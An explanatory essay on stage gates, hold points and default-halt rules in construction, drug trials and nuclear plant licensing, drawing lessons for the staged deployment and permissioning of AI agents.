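# Stage gates and hold points as models for the gradual rollout of AI

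## What stage gates and hold points are

A stage gate is a decision point between two stages of a project, where somebody continues the project, sends it back for more work, holds it or ends it. A hold point is a narrower kind of checkpoint, which work may not pass until a named party releases it. The term "stage gate" comes from company product development, and "hold point" comes from engineering inspection. The two overlap a good deal. Industries that expose people to a new product in steps, such as drug making and reactor building, use some version of one or both.

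AI systems also reach people in steps. A developer's own staff use a new model first, then a few customers, then everyone. Meanwhile, the system may go from giving advice to acting with a person's approval, then to acting alone. Each step is small, and a different person may decide on each one, such as a research lead, a product manager, or an engineer who is tired of approving every action. The system can end up with a reach and a degree of independence that nobody decided on as a whole.

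*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often deploy their most advanced systems inside the company first, and that outsiders know far less about those decisions than about public releases. Some researchers cited in the paper suspect that companies may largely lack internal rules for these decisions. They are judging from outside, so they could be wrong about any given company. Still, the paper classes the problem as one of implementation, meaning that people broadly agree on good practice but developers have yet to put it in place.

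### The parts of a gate

A stage is a period of work with a limit on what may happen in it, such as how many people take a drug or how much power a reactor produces. *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2026), a draft guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sets out six stages: siting, design, construction, commissioning (testing the plant before it enters service), operation and decommissioning. Stages may overlap if national law permits it, and a regulator may put several hold points inside a single stage. One licence can also cover several decisions. A country can license construction and operation together and still make the operator stop before loading fuel, before first criticality (when the reactor first sustains a chain reaction) and before raising power.

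An acceptance criterion is a condition, written before a test, that the result must meet for the next step to go ahead. The timing matters because people who have already seen a result and want to proceed can usually find some standard that it meets. For frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, the usual criterion is a capability threshold, a level of skill in an area such as biology or hacking at which the developer has promised to take some action. Ziosi and colleagues describe some developers, including Meta, using thresholds as tripwires, so that crossing one means no release or an end to development. Anthropic and OpenAI have used them more as a series of steps, where each crossing calls for stronger safeguards and development can continue as long as the safeguards keep up.

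The gatekeeper is the person or body with authority to release or refuse the next step. In nuclear licensing this is the regulator, which gives its permission in writing. But a gatekeeper can also be someone inside the company. Under *§ 72.160 Licensee inspection*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule on the storage of spent fuel, a project may include hold points past which work should not proceed without the consent of the company's designated representative. The rule still requires some independence, since people cannot inspect their own work. The company must also write any hold points into the project documents, where an outsider can later find them.

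A waiver is a recorded permission to go ahead even though a criterion is not met. The NRC's rule on codes and standards for reactors has a similar provision. In a version archived in 2009, the director of one of two named offices could authorise an alternative to certain requirements if the applicant showed either that the alternative would still give an acceptable level of quality and safety, or that compliance would cause hardship or unusual difficulty without a compensating gain in quality and safety. The second ground is looser because it lets the applicant argue from the difficulty of complying. Even so, the rule specifies who may grant an exception and on what grounds, and it puts the burden of proof on the applicant.

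The last part is the default, which is what happens if the gatekeeper does nothing. Under a default halt, the next step stays forbidden. Under a default proceed, it becomes allowed, either immediately or after a set time.

### Hold points and witness points

Construction inspectors call a check a hold point if work stops by default, and a witness point if work continues by default. In Hutchies' *Hold and Witness Points*, a page from an Australian builder's quality manual, work may not pass a hold point without authorisation from a designated person, who might be the client's representative, a consultant or a public authority. At a witness point, that person has a chance to inspect, but work may continue whether or not they do. In Aconex's *Hold Point / Witness Point*, a help page for construction software, work at a hold point waits until whoever inspected it issues a "Hold Point Release",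 so a lack of response does not count as approval.

The length of the wait at a witness point depends on the contract. According to InfraLens' *Witness Point*, a glossary entry for engineers, the site engineer notifies the inspector, typically waits 24 to 48 hours, and continues if nobody comes. InfraLens reserves witness points for routine, reversible stages where an inspection is desirable but not essential.

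Practitioners differ on what a witness point requires. On the American Welding Society's forum, a contributor named thirdeye (2004) wrote that a witness point also requires inspection and acceptance, and that fabrication may continue beforehand only if the later work does not obstruct the inspection. Under this stricter definition, the inspector must still accept or reject the work eventually, whereas under the glossary's definition that may never happen. If an AI company says it has invited an outside tester to "witness" a release, readers would want to know which definition it is using.

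A second ambiguity is what must happen before work can continue past a hold point. IADC's *Hold Point*, a lexicon entry from the International Association of Drilling Contractors, collects definitions from the American Petroleum Institute's inspection codes. For pressure vessels, repair work stops until someone has performed the required inspection. For piping, it stops until someone has performed and verified it. Read literally, the pressure vessel definition lets work resume after the inspection, whatever the inspector found. The rest of the code presumably deals with bad results, but doing a test and passing it are separate conditions. A developer that promises to run an evaluation before release has therefore promised less than one that promises to release only if the evaluation produces a particular result.

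The IAEA's guide on building nuclear installations advises regulators to choose hold points that let them observe or test the work before irreversible steps that matter for safety, and check whether the builder is ready for the next stage. Its examples include excavation down to rock, first concrete, the installation of major safety equipment and the arrival of fuel on site. Pouring concrete, for instance, covers the steel reinforcement, so nobody can inspect the steel afterward. A strict gate at the end can't make up for a missing one at the start because, as the IAEA notes, commissioning cannot test every aspect of the design. The guide also asks regulators to announce hold points as early as possible so that builders can schedule around them.

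### One agent, with and without gates

Suppose a furniture wholesaler buys an AI agent to help with purchasing. In January the agent can read stock levels and supplier prices, and it suggests orders that a clerk types in. The suggestions are mostly good and the typing is dull, so in March an engineer gives the agent write access to the order system. The clerk still makes the payments. In July the clerk goes on holiday, and the finance manager lets the agent pay invoices under £2,000 until the clerk is back. Nobody remembers to withdraw the permission, so in September the agent is still spending the firm's money on its own. Two people each made one sensible change, but no one considered whether an AI system should do the firm's buying.

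The firm had a weekly report of the agent's mistakes from the beginning. By the end of February, it showed 11 wrong suggestions out of 500. People read that, thought it was not bad, and carried on.

The same rollout could have a gate at each step. Before the trial starts, the operations director writes down that the agent may have write access after 500 suggestions with no more than 5 wrong, and none wrong about a supplier's bank details. She does not run the project, and only she can release the step. Until she does, a setting that the engineer cannot change keeps the agent's account read-only. The February report shows the same 11 mistakes, which is over the limit, so the agent does not get write access in March. The team finds that most of the errors come from one supplier that lists chairs in packs of four. They fix the problem and run another 500 suggestions.

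Spending authority gets a stricter criterion, because a payment is harder to undo than a draft order. If the agent hasn't met it by the clerk's holiday, the invoices wait, or the director signs a waiver that states the limit and expires the day the clerk returns. The whole process takes the firm some months and may annoy a few suppliers. Five may also have been the wrong number, but someone chose it before seeing the result, and someone had to answer when the agent missed it.

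*Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026), a framework for AI tools that help analysts defend computer networks, gives an engineering review board three gates. Gate 0 opens an offline trial. Gate 1 opens a pilot in "shadow mode", in which the tool works alongside the analysts with read-only access. The board may not open this gate until the success criteria for the pilot are complete. Gate 2 opens controlled use in production. The framework also sets stop conditions, including excessive privileges, missing audit logs, the ability to write to live systems, and any inability to roll back.

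Gate 2 is the weak spot because it mostly requires that documents be available to the board: pilot outcomes, cost reports, and a record that someone has accepted the remaining risk. A bad report would still meet that requirement. The stop conditions are harder to dispute because they depend on facts such as whether an audit log exists.

### Why gradual exposure is not enough

Releasing a system gradually is useful because it can reveal an agent's faults when it has a hundred users rather than a million. But a gradual release only provides information and doesn't require anyone to act on it. In February, the wholesaler's staff ignored what they had learned.

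Software teams that test AI systems have had to make this distinction explicit, because a program has to do something definite with each result. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes three layers of tests, each of which returns a verdict of promote, hold or rollback. Rollback means that fewer than 60% of the checks in that layer passed. Under the written rules, a single rollback blocks the release, and all three layers must return promote before it goes out. In the pipeline the team has built, only the first layer is an automatic gate. The other two produce reports that people consult when they decide by hand, so a rollback verdict from layer two is only advice for now. The plan is for teams to add the other layers as gates once they have more confidence in them. That seems a fair reason to wait, since people will soon stop respecting a gate that blocks releases because of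 bad tests.

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) goes further and gives every measurement its own setting. Its method is for systems that answer questions from a store of documents. If a measurement set to "block" fails, the item stops. If one set to "review" fails, the item goes to a person. A failure on "observe" appears in the report but never affects the decision. Teams can downgrade most checks, but a fixed list of critical failures, including leaked personal data and signs of an injection attack (hidden instructions meant to hijack the system), will stop the item whatever the setting.

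### Six questions to ask of a gate

The same six questions apply to a clinical trial, a rocket launch and the release of a model.

1. What is the gatekeeper releasing? It may be a higher dose, a reactor at partial power, or a permission. With AI the object is easy to misdescribe, because the same model with a new tool or a larger budget is, for safety purposes, a different thing. Small changes also accumulate. The IAEA warns builders that several minor departures from the requirements can together make a safety-significant change that nobody foresaw.

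2. What evidence counts, and who set the standard? In aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and the manufacturers do not. It also matters how the gate treats missing evidence. Under *AGO AI Quality Gate*, an item with no test results comes out as "not evaluable", which is different from a pass.

3. Who decides? The things to look for are whether the gatekeeper gains from a yes, and whether they can say no and keep their job. A release from an outside gatekeeper does not move the responsibility, either: the IAEA holds that the operator keeps prime responsibility for safety even when it has complied with every requirement.

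4. What happens if nobody decides? Designers often leave this open. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents whose behaviour varies from run to run, defines a deployment gate with three outcomes. The gate deploys the agent if the test suite passes and the tests cover at least a minimum share of what they should, and it blocks the agent if the suite fails. Inconclusive results, or too little coverage, go to a person, on the pragmatic ground that teams may prefer human oversight to blocking every deployment. The definition does not settle whether the agent waits or ships while that person is away.

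5. Who may grant exceptions? A project with no route for exceptions will probably acquire an informal one. A formal route at least leaves a name and a reason on file, and someone can count how often people use it.

6. Can anyone undo the step? A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, and recall is among the options that Ziosi and colleagues list for a deployed model whose risk turns out to be unacceptable. It cannot call back model weights that strangers have downloaded, or money that an agent has spent. Where a step is reversible, a gate can also close again after it has opened. When a regulator halts a nuclear installation after a safety reassessment, the IAEA would have the work resume only once the operator has satisfied the regulator that it is safe.

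## Drug trials and their rules for starting and stopping

In the United States, a company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new drug on people and again before selling it. Testing may start if the FDA does nothing about the first application, but the drug can't be sold unless the FDA approves the second.

### From the laboratory to the first volunteer

Suppose a company has a pill for rheumatoid arthritis that works in mice. Before giving it to a person, the company must send the FDA an Investigational New Drug application, or IND. Under the US federal regulations in the eCFR, the application includes the animal toxicology results, a description of how the company makes the drug, and a protocol, or written plan for the trial. The company must also identify the people who reviewed the animal results and concluded that a human trial was reasonably safe.

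The IND takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order to delay or suspend a trial. The FDA can also allow the trial to start sooner. If the 30 days pass without a hold, the trial can begin without the FDA's explicit approval, much as work can continue past a witness point if the inspector doesn't turn up within 48 hours.

The company must also commit to having an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that protects research subjects, review and approve each study. A trial therefore cannot start just because the regulator has not objected within 30 days. Adopting the 30-day rule in another field without the review board would create a much weaker safeguard.

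The FDA can hold a phase 1 trial, the first stage of human testing, if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, if the investigators are unqualified, or if the application has too little information to assess the risk. Missing evidence therefore counts against the applicant. Under the eCFR, the FDA can also hold a later trial if its plan is clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives, since such a trial would expose people to risk for nothing.

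A hold also reverses the default that a trial may start once the FDA's initial 30-day review period ends. After the company sends a complete response to the FDA's concerns, the agency again has 30 days to reply. If it misses that deadline, the company still may not proceed until the FDA tells it that the hold is over.

Some companies wanted weaker holds. *New drug antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations part 3*, part of the FDA's 1987 rulemaking, includes the agency's response to a comment that most holds should not take effect until the company had exhausted its appeals. The FDA replied that the procedure had to suit reviewers who get little time to decide. Under the commenter's proposal, a doubtful trial could have kept recruiting for months during the appeals. Under the current rule, a division director can impose a hold by telephone and has up to 30 days to explain it in writing.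 Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the agency first tries to settle the problem with the company.

Holds are fairly common, and many are temporary. *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026), a comment from the National Center for Health Research, a US non-profit, cites figures showing that the FDA's main drug centre received 1,410 initial applications in fiscal year 2013 and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold. More than half of the held applications became active within a year, and most of the holds involved problems with manufacturing and quality control. Bioprocess Online (2023), a trade publication, gives an average of 664 holds a year across the FDA between 2017 and 2021. The two counts cover different years and perhaps different parts of the agency, but the gap suggests that the FDA places many holds on trials after the initial application.

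### Pressure to start sooner

The FDA is now trying to shorten the path to the first human dose. In *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (FDA, 2026), Karim Mikhail, acting head of the agency's biologics centre, wrote that phase 1 trials may take up to two years in the United States but take nine months in China. He also wrote that companies routinely submit more data than the agency needs because they fear a hold. In *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*, Wu (2026) reported the formal launch in September of a pilot that pairs drug makers with research institutions.

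Under the FDA's *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), the institutions can advise companies and do preliminary reviews, but only the FDA still decides whether a trial may begin or goes on hold. The 30-day review period starts when the last part of the application arrives. Since FDA staff will already have seen the earlier parts, they may be able to let the trial begin before the period ends. Wicks (2026), in *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*, points out that most of the change comes before the review period starts. Some of the largest time savings may come from doing the ethics review and the hospital contracts while the FDA is still reviewing the application.

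The National Center for Health Research opposed the pilot as proposed. It argued that the FDA had not shown the 30-day review to be a major barrier, and cited a median of about 8.3 years of clinical development for innovative drugs, of which 30 days is about 1%. This is a good argument against shortening the review, but a weaker one against the pilot, which leaves the review mostly unchanged.

Its other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the drug company would eventually pay the institution that advises it, and that institution might also run the trial and operate the IRB. The company's paid adviser would then control the one approval that a trial can't start without. The FDA saw the problem too, and asked commenters how to handle an institution in both roles. A subtler risk is that FDA officials who have helped to shape an application may find it awkward to refuse it. Wicks reports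 that officials said they intend to "stay true" to the advice they give along the way.

### Three phases and a final yes

The company with the arthritis pill now has three phases of trials ahead. The table shows the question each phase is usually meant to answer, its usual size, and what has to happen before it can begin.

| Step | Main question | Typical number of people | What allows it to begin |
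|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | What does the drug do in the body, and what dose can people tolerate? | 20 to 80 | 30 days without a hold, and IRB approval |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work for this disease, and what are the common short-term side effects? | Up to several hundred | Protocol sent to the FDA, and IRB approval |
| Phase 3 | Do the benefits outweigh the risks, and what should the label tell doctors? | Several hundred to several thousand | Protocol sent to the FDA, and IRB approval |
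| Sale | Does the evidence meet the legal standard for safety and effectiveness? | Anyone with a prescription | FDA approval |

The FDA has no formal gate between phases. Once the IND is in effect, the company can begin a new study as soon as it has submitted the protocol and the IRB has approved it, with no second 30-day wait. The company can request a meeting at the end of phase 2, partly to judge whether phase 3 is safe, but under the eCFR, scheduling this meeting is not supposed to delay the move to phase 3. What FDA staff say at the meeting is advice unless it comes with a hold order. The company decides whether to go on to the next phase, but the FDA can veto this at any time.

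By contrast, federal law forbids the company from selling the drug until it has filed a marketing application and the FDA has approved it. The agency aims to answer within ten months for a standard review of a new kind of drug and six for a priority review, both counted from the end of a 60-day filing period, but the company must keep waiting if the agency misses its target.

The United States began with the opposite default. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, an application to sell a drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA acted. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the end of 1961 doctors in Europe had linked the drug to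 severe birth defects. Thalidomide had stayed off the US market only because one reviewer kept objecting. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that the FDA must approve a drug before it can be sold, and the applicant must provide evidence that it works. People who propose an "FDA for AI" usually have the 1962 version in mind.

### Dosing one person first

Phase 1 trials also have gates inside them. In a dose-escalation trial, the first small group gets a dose that animal results suggest is well below anything harmful. The team waits, reviews the results, and gives the next group a higher dose only if those results are within the protocol's limits. This limits the risk to later groups, but it doesn't protect people within a group if they all get the drug at nearly the same time, as happened in London in March 2006.

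The drug was TGN1412, an antibody from the German company TeGenero that directly stimulates T cells, a kind of immune cell. Parexel, a contract research company, ran the trial in a unit it leased at Northwick Park Hospital. It planned to test 32 healthy volunteers in groups of eight, giving six in each group the drug and two a placebo.

In *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412*, Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), the hospital doctors who took over the men's care, describe what happened to the first group. The volunteers received infusions ten minutes apart, each lasting three to six minutes. The dose of TGN1412 was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, about one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated. Five of the six men given the drug developed severe headaches 50 to 90 minutes after infusion. Within 12 to 16 hours, all six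 were critically ill, with injured lungs and failing kidneys. All of them survived, though two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

With ten minutes between infusions, the eighth starts 70 minutes after the first. At least six of the eight infusions had begun by the time of the earliest headache, even if it was in the first man dosed. Although staff could set up the next drip in ten minutes, that was far too short a time to learn anything from the last one. Under the protocol, blood samples went off site eight hours after infusion, so the doctors did not have the results as the men got worse.

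The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) describes how both the UK medicines regulator and a research ethics committee reviewed and approved the plan for this trial. The regulator's medical assessor did not query the interval between volunteers or the choice of healthy people. The ethics committee asked about payments to volunteers and screening for tuberculosis, but not about dosing eight men within two hours. It also had a letter on TeGenero's notepaper in which an immunologist called the risk of cytokine release, a flood of immune signalling molecules, low but impossible to exclude. The trial could not start without explicit approval, but this default halt did no good because neither reviewer questioned the short interval between doses.

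The inquiries that followed concentrated on the waiting time between subjects. CORDIS's *experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, a European Commission news item, reports that an expert group under Gordon Duff advised giving the first dose of a novel and potentially higher-risk drug to one person, then leaving enough time for a reaction before dosing anyone else. The Royal Statistical Society wanted every protocol to specify and justify the interval between subjects, and to give the delay between taking a blood sample and having the result. If the interval is shorter than that delay, the next subject gets the drug before the team can learn of a problem that only the blood test would show.

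*Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* recounts that the European Medicines Agency issued a guideline on first-in-human trials in 2007 and revised it after a volunteer died in a trial in Rennes, France, in 2016. Earlier, lower doses of the drug had caused no apparent trouble. One man went to hospital in the evening, a warning that the London doctors had lacked, but staff gave the others in his group their next dose the following morning. French inspectors later criticised the company running the trial for this. The revised European guideline puts more weight on stopping rules written into the protocol.

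### Looking early without fooling yourself

In phase 3, thousands of patients may take a drug for years. Someone should notice before the end if it is killing them, or if it is saving so many that the placebo group is missing out. But the company has money at stake, and doctors who know how the trial is going may start to treat or recruit patients differently.

Interim results usually go to an independent data monitoring board, a small group of clinicians and statisticians with no stake in the result. The board sees the outcomes for each group of patients at agreed times, while the company and the trial doctors do not. It then recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, makes the final decision, though few sponsors would want to justify ignoring a recommendation to stop. US regulations require a board only for certain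 emergency research without patients' consent. For other trials, sponsors set one up by custom, mostly when the trial is large or patients may die.

A board that checks a trial's results repeatedly needs a stricter standard for each check than one that checks only once. If a drug does nothing, a trial with a single test at the 5% level will show a "significant" difference by chance one time in twenty. If the board tests five times and stops at the first significant result, a false positive is more likely, because any of the five tests could produce one.

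Suppose a trial has five equal batches of patients. Let X₁ to X₅ be the differences between drug and placebo in each batch, scaled so that, if the drug has no effect, each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After k batches the running total is Sₖ = X₁ + … + Xₖ, and the usual test statistic is Zₖ = Sₖ/√k. Under the ordinary 5% test, the result is statistically significant when Zₖ is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

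The five tests are correlated because each look includes all the earlier data. The correlation between looks j and k (with j the earlier) is √(j/k), so the fourth and fifth looks have a correlation of 0.89 and mostly agree. With this overlap, the chance of at least one false positive is 14.2%, nearly three times the 5% that the trial's readers would expect. If the tests were independent, it would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%.

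Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a popular remedy in 1979. Their method stops the trial if the running total, Sₖ, goes above 4.56 or below −4.56, and this barrier is the same at every look. Since Zₖ = Sₖ/√k, the barrier for the usual statistic, Zₖ, is 4.56/√k, which is very high at first and falls at each look.

| Look | Share of data | False-positive rate so far, using 1.96 each time | O'Brien–Fleming boundary for Z | p-value needed to stop |
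|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5.0% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 8.3% | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 10.7% | 2.63 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 80% | 12.6% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 14.2% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

With these boundaries, the chance of a false positive over all five looks is back to 5%, and the threshold for the final test rises only slightly, from 1.96 to 2.04. Two years earlier, Stuart Pocock had proposed using the same boundary at every look, about 2.41, which makes early stopping easier but requires a stronger final result.

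For example, a trial's first batch might have 100 patients on the drug, of whom 19 die, and 100 on placebo, of whom 32 die. That gives a Z of about 2.1, which would count as significant in a trial of that size with one planned test. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, the board continues the trial, because with 32 deaths on placebo it would stop only if six or fewer patients had died on the drug. Without a preset boundary, the board would have had to debate whether to stop after already seeing 13 more deaths on placebo than on the drug.

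### What early stopping does to the answer

JUPITER, a well-known trial of the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin in 17,802 people, ended early for benefit. Paul Ridker and colleagues reported in 2008 that the results had crossed an O'Brien–Fleming boundary at the first planned look at efficacy, and that the monitoring board then voted to recommend stopping. After a median follow-up of 1.9 years, 142 people on the drug and 251 on placebo had had a heart attack, a stroke or another cardiovascular event that the trial counted. The rate was 44% lower on the drug.

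The standard objection is that trials stopped in this way exaggerate the benefit. A trial stops early only when the running total is unusually high, which can happen because the drug is good or because the early patients happened to do well. If a trial has five looks and a 90% chance of detecting the effect its designers expect, and they are exactly right about that effect, the observed effect must be more than three times the true one to cross the barrier at the first look. It must be more than one and a half times the true effect at the second look, but only about 4% above it at the third, so the problem is mainly with very early stops.

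Dirk Bassler and colleagues checked this against real trials in 2010. They compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but had not stopped early. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the full-length trials found that a treatment cut deaths by 20%, the stopped ones would typically have shown a cut of about 43%. Other statisticians replied that the comparison was biased, because removing the trials that stopped on high results leaves a group that underestimates the benefit on average. That is a fair criticism of the size of the gap, but the arithmetic above does not depend on Bassler's data.

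JUPITER had recorded 393 of a planned 520 events by the time of its report, which limits how much luck could have inflated the result. The short follow-up is more worrying, because doctors reported new diabetes in 270 people on the drug and 216 on placebo, and a longer trial would have given more evidence about that difference. When a trial crosses its boundary for benefit, the board has enough evidence that the drug works, but it may not yet have enough evidence about harm.

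### Who ends a drug project

Few drug programmes pass all of these gates. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, and two data companies tracked US drug programmes from 2011 to 2020, counting each pairing of a drug with a disease as one programme. They found that 52.0% of programmes in phase 1 moved to phase 2, 28.9% of those in phase 2 moved to phase 3, and 57.8% of those in phase 3 led to a marketing application. The FDA approved 90.6% of the applications. Multiplied together, these rates give a programme entering phase 1 a 7.9% chance of approval.

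Out of 1,000 programmes that enter phase 1, about 520 reach phase 2, 150 reach phase 3, 87 lead to an FDA application and 79 reach the market. The FDA's final decision accounts for about 8 of the 921 failures. The rest end before the sponsor applies to sell the drug, and in nearly all of those cases the sponsor formally makes the decision to stop.

That understates the regulator's importance. Some programmes end after a clinical hold, and others after FDA staff have told the company that its evidence will not be enough. More basically, companies run phase 3 trials because they can't sell their drugs without them. The FDA's approval rate is high partly because companies seldom pay for an application they expect the agency to reject. A company deciding whether to drop a weak drug after phase 2 knows that the next phase is expensive and that outsiders will judge the result. If it could sell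 the drug after phase 2, it would have much less reason to stop.

Records of stopped trials give some of the reasons for stopping but do not show who made the decision. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* used a language model to sort the stated reasons for 28,561 stopped trials in a US registry. The most common reason was too few participants, at 36.67%. Negative results, such as doubts about whether the drug worked, accounted for 7.6%, and safety or side effects for about 3.4%. Safety stops were relatively more common in phase 1, and stops for negative results in phases 2 and 3, as expected from what each phase tests. *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* examined a smaller sample of 905 trials that had ended early and found that 68% stopped for reasons other than the trial's own scientific data.

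These lists of trials stopped early understate how often evidence stops a drug. A drug that fails in phase 2 has often failed in a trial that ran to its planned end, so it never appears in them. A company may also abandon a badly recruited trial and start a better one. The 28.9% success rate in phase 2 is the better guide to how often drugs fail at a gate.

### Accelerated approval

The weak point of the system is accelerated approval, which lets a drug through the final gate before all the evidence is in. The FDA created it in 1992, when people with HIV were dying before trials that measured survival could finish. The company has to show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It then has to run a confirmatory trial, usually while already selling the drug. This can be a sensible trade for a patient with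 a fatal disease and no good options, provided that the confirmatory trial happens and somebody acts on the result.

Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows what can go wrong. In March 2019 the company stopped two phase 3 trials after a planned analysis predicted they would fail. Once the company had collected the remaining data, one trial showed 22% less decline at the high dose than on placebo, and the other showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the positive trial could count as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain, and none voted yes.

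In June 2021, the FDA granted aducanumab accelerated approval because it clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The agency had not asked its advisers to consider amyloid as a basis for approval, and three of them resigned. One can defend amyloid as a surrogate, and some later drugs that clear it have slowed decline modestly. But the trials' criterion, written in advance, was how well patients thought and functioned. The problem is that the FDA approved the drug on a different criterion after the results on that one were contradictory.

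Biogen had until 2030 to report the results of a confirmatory trial. In 2022 Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, limited its coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials, and few people ever took it. Biogen gave up on the drug in January 2024 and ended the trial before it produced a result.

Late confirmatory trials were already a known problem. In September 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 104 accelerated approvals with incomplete confirmatory trials, 35 of which were past their original planned completion dates. Even after a trial finds no benefit, withdrawing the drug can take years. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011, and its confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019. The FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the company contested it and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023. Before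 approval, a company has to wait for the FDA to act before it can sell a drug, but after accelerated approval it benefits from delay because it can keep selling.

In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must now report progress every 180 days, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug if the company does not pursue the trial with due diligence or the trial fails to confirm the benefit. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what "under way" means. In general, the trial should have a target completion date and plans that make that date believable, and enrolment should have begun. When the FDA requires this, the company has to start fulfilling its promise before the gate, while it still needs the agency's approval.

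The FDA still grants accelerated approvals. The Cancer Letter's *FDA grants an accelerated approval to neladalkib for ALK+ NSCLC* (2026) reported one on 4 December 2026, for adults with a form of advanced lung cancer who had already had other treatment. The 2022 law makes it easier to withdraw a drug approved this way, but the FDA still has to start the process, and the drug stays on sale until the process ends. The European Union's nearest equivalent, a conditional marketing authorisation, lasts one year, and the company has to apply to renew it.

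## Nuclear plants from acceptance criteria to full power

A US company that builds a nuclear reactor may not load fuel until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has found that the plant meets written criteria. After that, the company raises the power in steps and mostly decides for itself when to take each one. Units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were the first reactors to start up under this process.

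### A list written before construction

US plants once needed a permit to build and then, when nearly finished, a separate licence to operate. The second decision could reopen large questions after the owner had paid for construction. The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire was finished in 1986 but held up until 1990, largely because neighbouring Massachusetts refused to take part in evacuation planning. The NRC introduced a combined licence for construction and operation in 1989, according to World Nuclear News' *Vogtle 3 approved to load fuel*.

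Under the combined licence, the NRC still makes a decision at the end, but a narrower one. The licence contains a list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC). Each entry states a design commitment, how the company will check it, and what result counts as a pass. By law, the criteria must be "necessary and sufficient" to give reasonable assurance that the company has built the plant as licensed and will run it that way. The NRC must find that the plant meets all the criteria before the company can load fuel, which counts as operating the plant. Members of the public can request a hearing at this point, but only on whether the plant meets the criteria.

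Southern Nuclear, which runs Vogtle for Georgia Power and the other owners, received the licences for Units 3 and 4 in February 2012. Unit 3 ended up with 398 inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAACs) and Unit 4 with 364, according to Georgia Power's *All ITAACs have been submitted for Vogtle Unit 4* (2023). On 3 August 2022 the NRC found that Unit 3 had met its acceptance criteria (NRC, 2022), and it made the same finding for Unit 4 on 28 July 2023 (NRC, 2023).

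For Unit 3, the NRC made its finding only five days after the company's last notice, because its staff had been reviewing the notices as they arrived. Bowman (2022), in *Finding That All Acceptance Criteria Are Met*, told the company that it could now operate the reactor. The letter's sign-off sheet shows that an NRC project manager had approved a draft in October 2020, more than 21 months before the plant was ready.

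### One criterion in full

Entry 265 for Unit 3 concerns the air in the control room. If radioactive material escapes, the operators have to stay at their desks, so the room has its own supply of bottled air, meant to last 72 hours. *ITAAC Closure Notification on Completion of ITAAC 2.2.05.07a.i* (Coleman, 2022) reported the company's results to the NRC. The table gives the main ones (scfm and cfm measure air flow in cubic feet per minute).

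| What the company tested | Acceptance criterion | Result for Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Air flow from the bottles | At least 60 scfm and no more than 70 | 67.82 scfm |
| Air pressure above that of the surrounding rooms | At least 0.125 inches of water | 0.16 inches |
| Air leaking in from outside | No more than 10 cfm | 5 cfm |
| Extra flow through the room's filter | At least 600 cfm above the bottle flow | 813 cfm |
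| Noise at the operators' desks | No more than 65 decibels | 61.6 decibels |
| Air quality | Breathable | Carbon dioxide below 0.5% |

Most of these criteria need little interpretation. The air flow has a maximum and a minimum, presumably because too fast a flow would empty the bottles early. "Breathable" needs more interpretation. The company recorded air quality for at least six hours, then extrapolated the data to 72 hours with up to 11 people in the room. The entry also covers displays and valves. In one test, staff cut the power to four valves and checked that each opened as designed.

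Other criteria are more bureaucratic. *Notice of Uncompleted ITAAC 225-days Prior to Initial Fuel Load* (Yox, 2016) lists several that begin "A report exists and concludes", including one that requires a report concluding that certain welds meet the engineering code. Someone still has to examine the welds with X-rays or ultrasound, and an authorised nuclear inspector signs the record. But the person who closes the entry reads a report about the welds, so the gate depends on the people who examined them. The complaint that the process replaces judgement with paperwork is therefore partly fair.

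### Changing the list during construction

Unit 3's licence originally had 875 entries and ended up with 398. The NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document*, which sets out the reasons for the Unit 3 finding, says the company asked for changes during construction and the NRC approved them as licence amendments. The drop can look alarming because the system's main attraction is that the criteria are written in advance, but the changes included merging entries and deleting duplicates.

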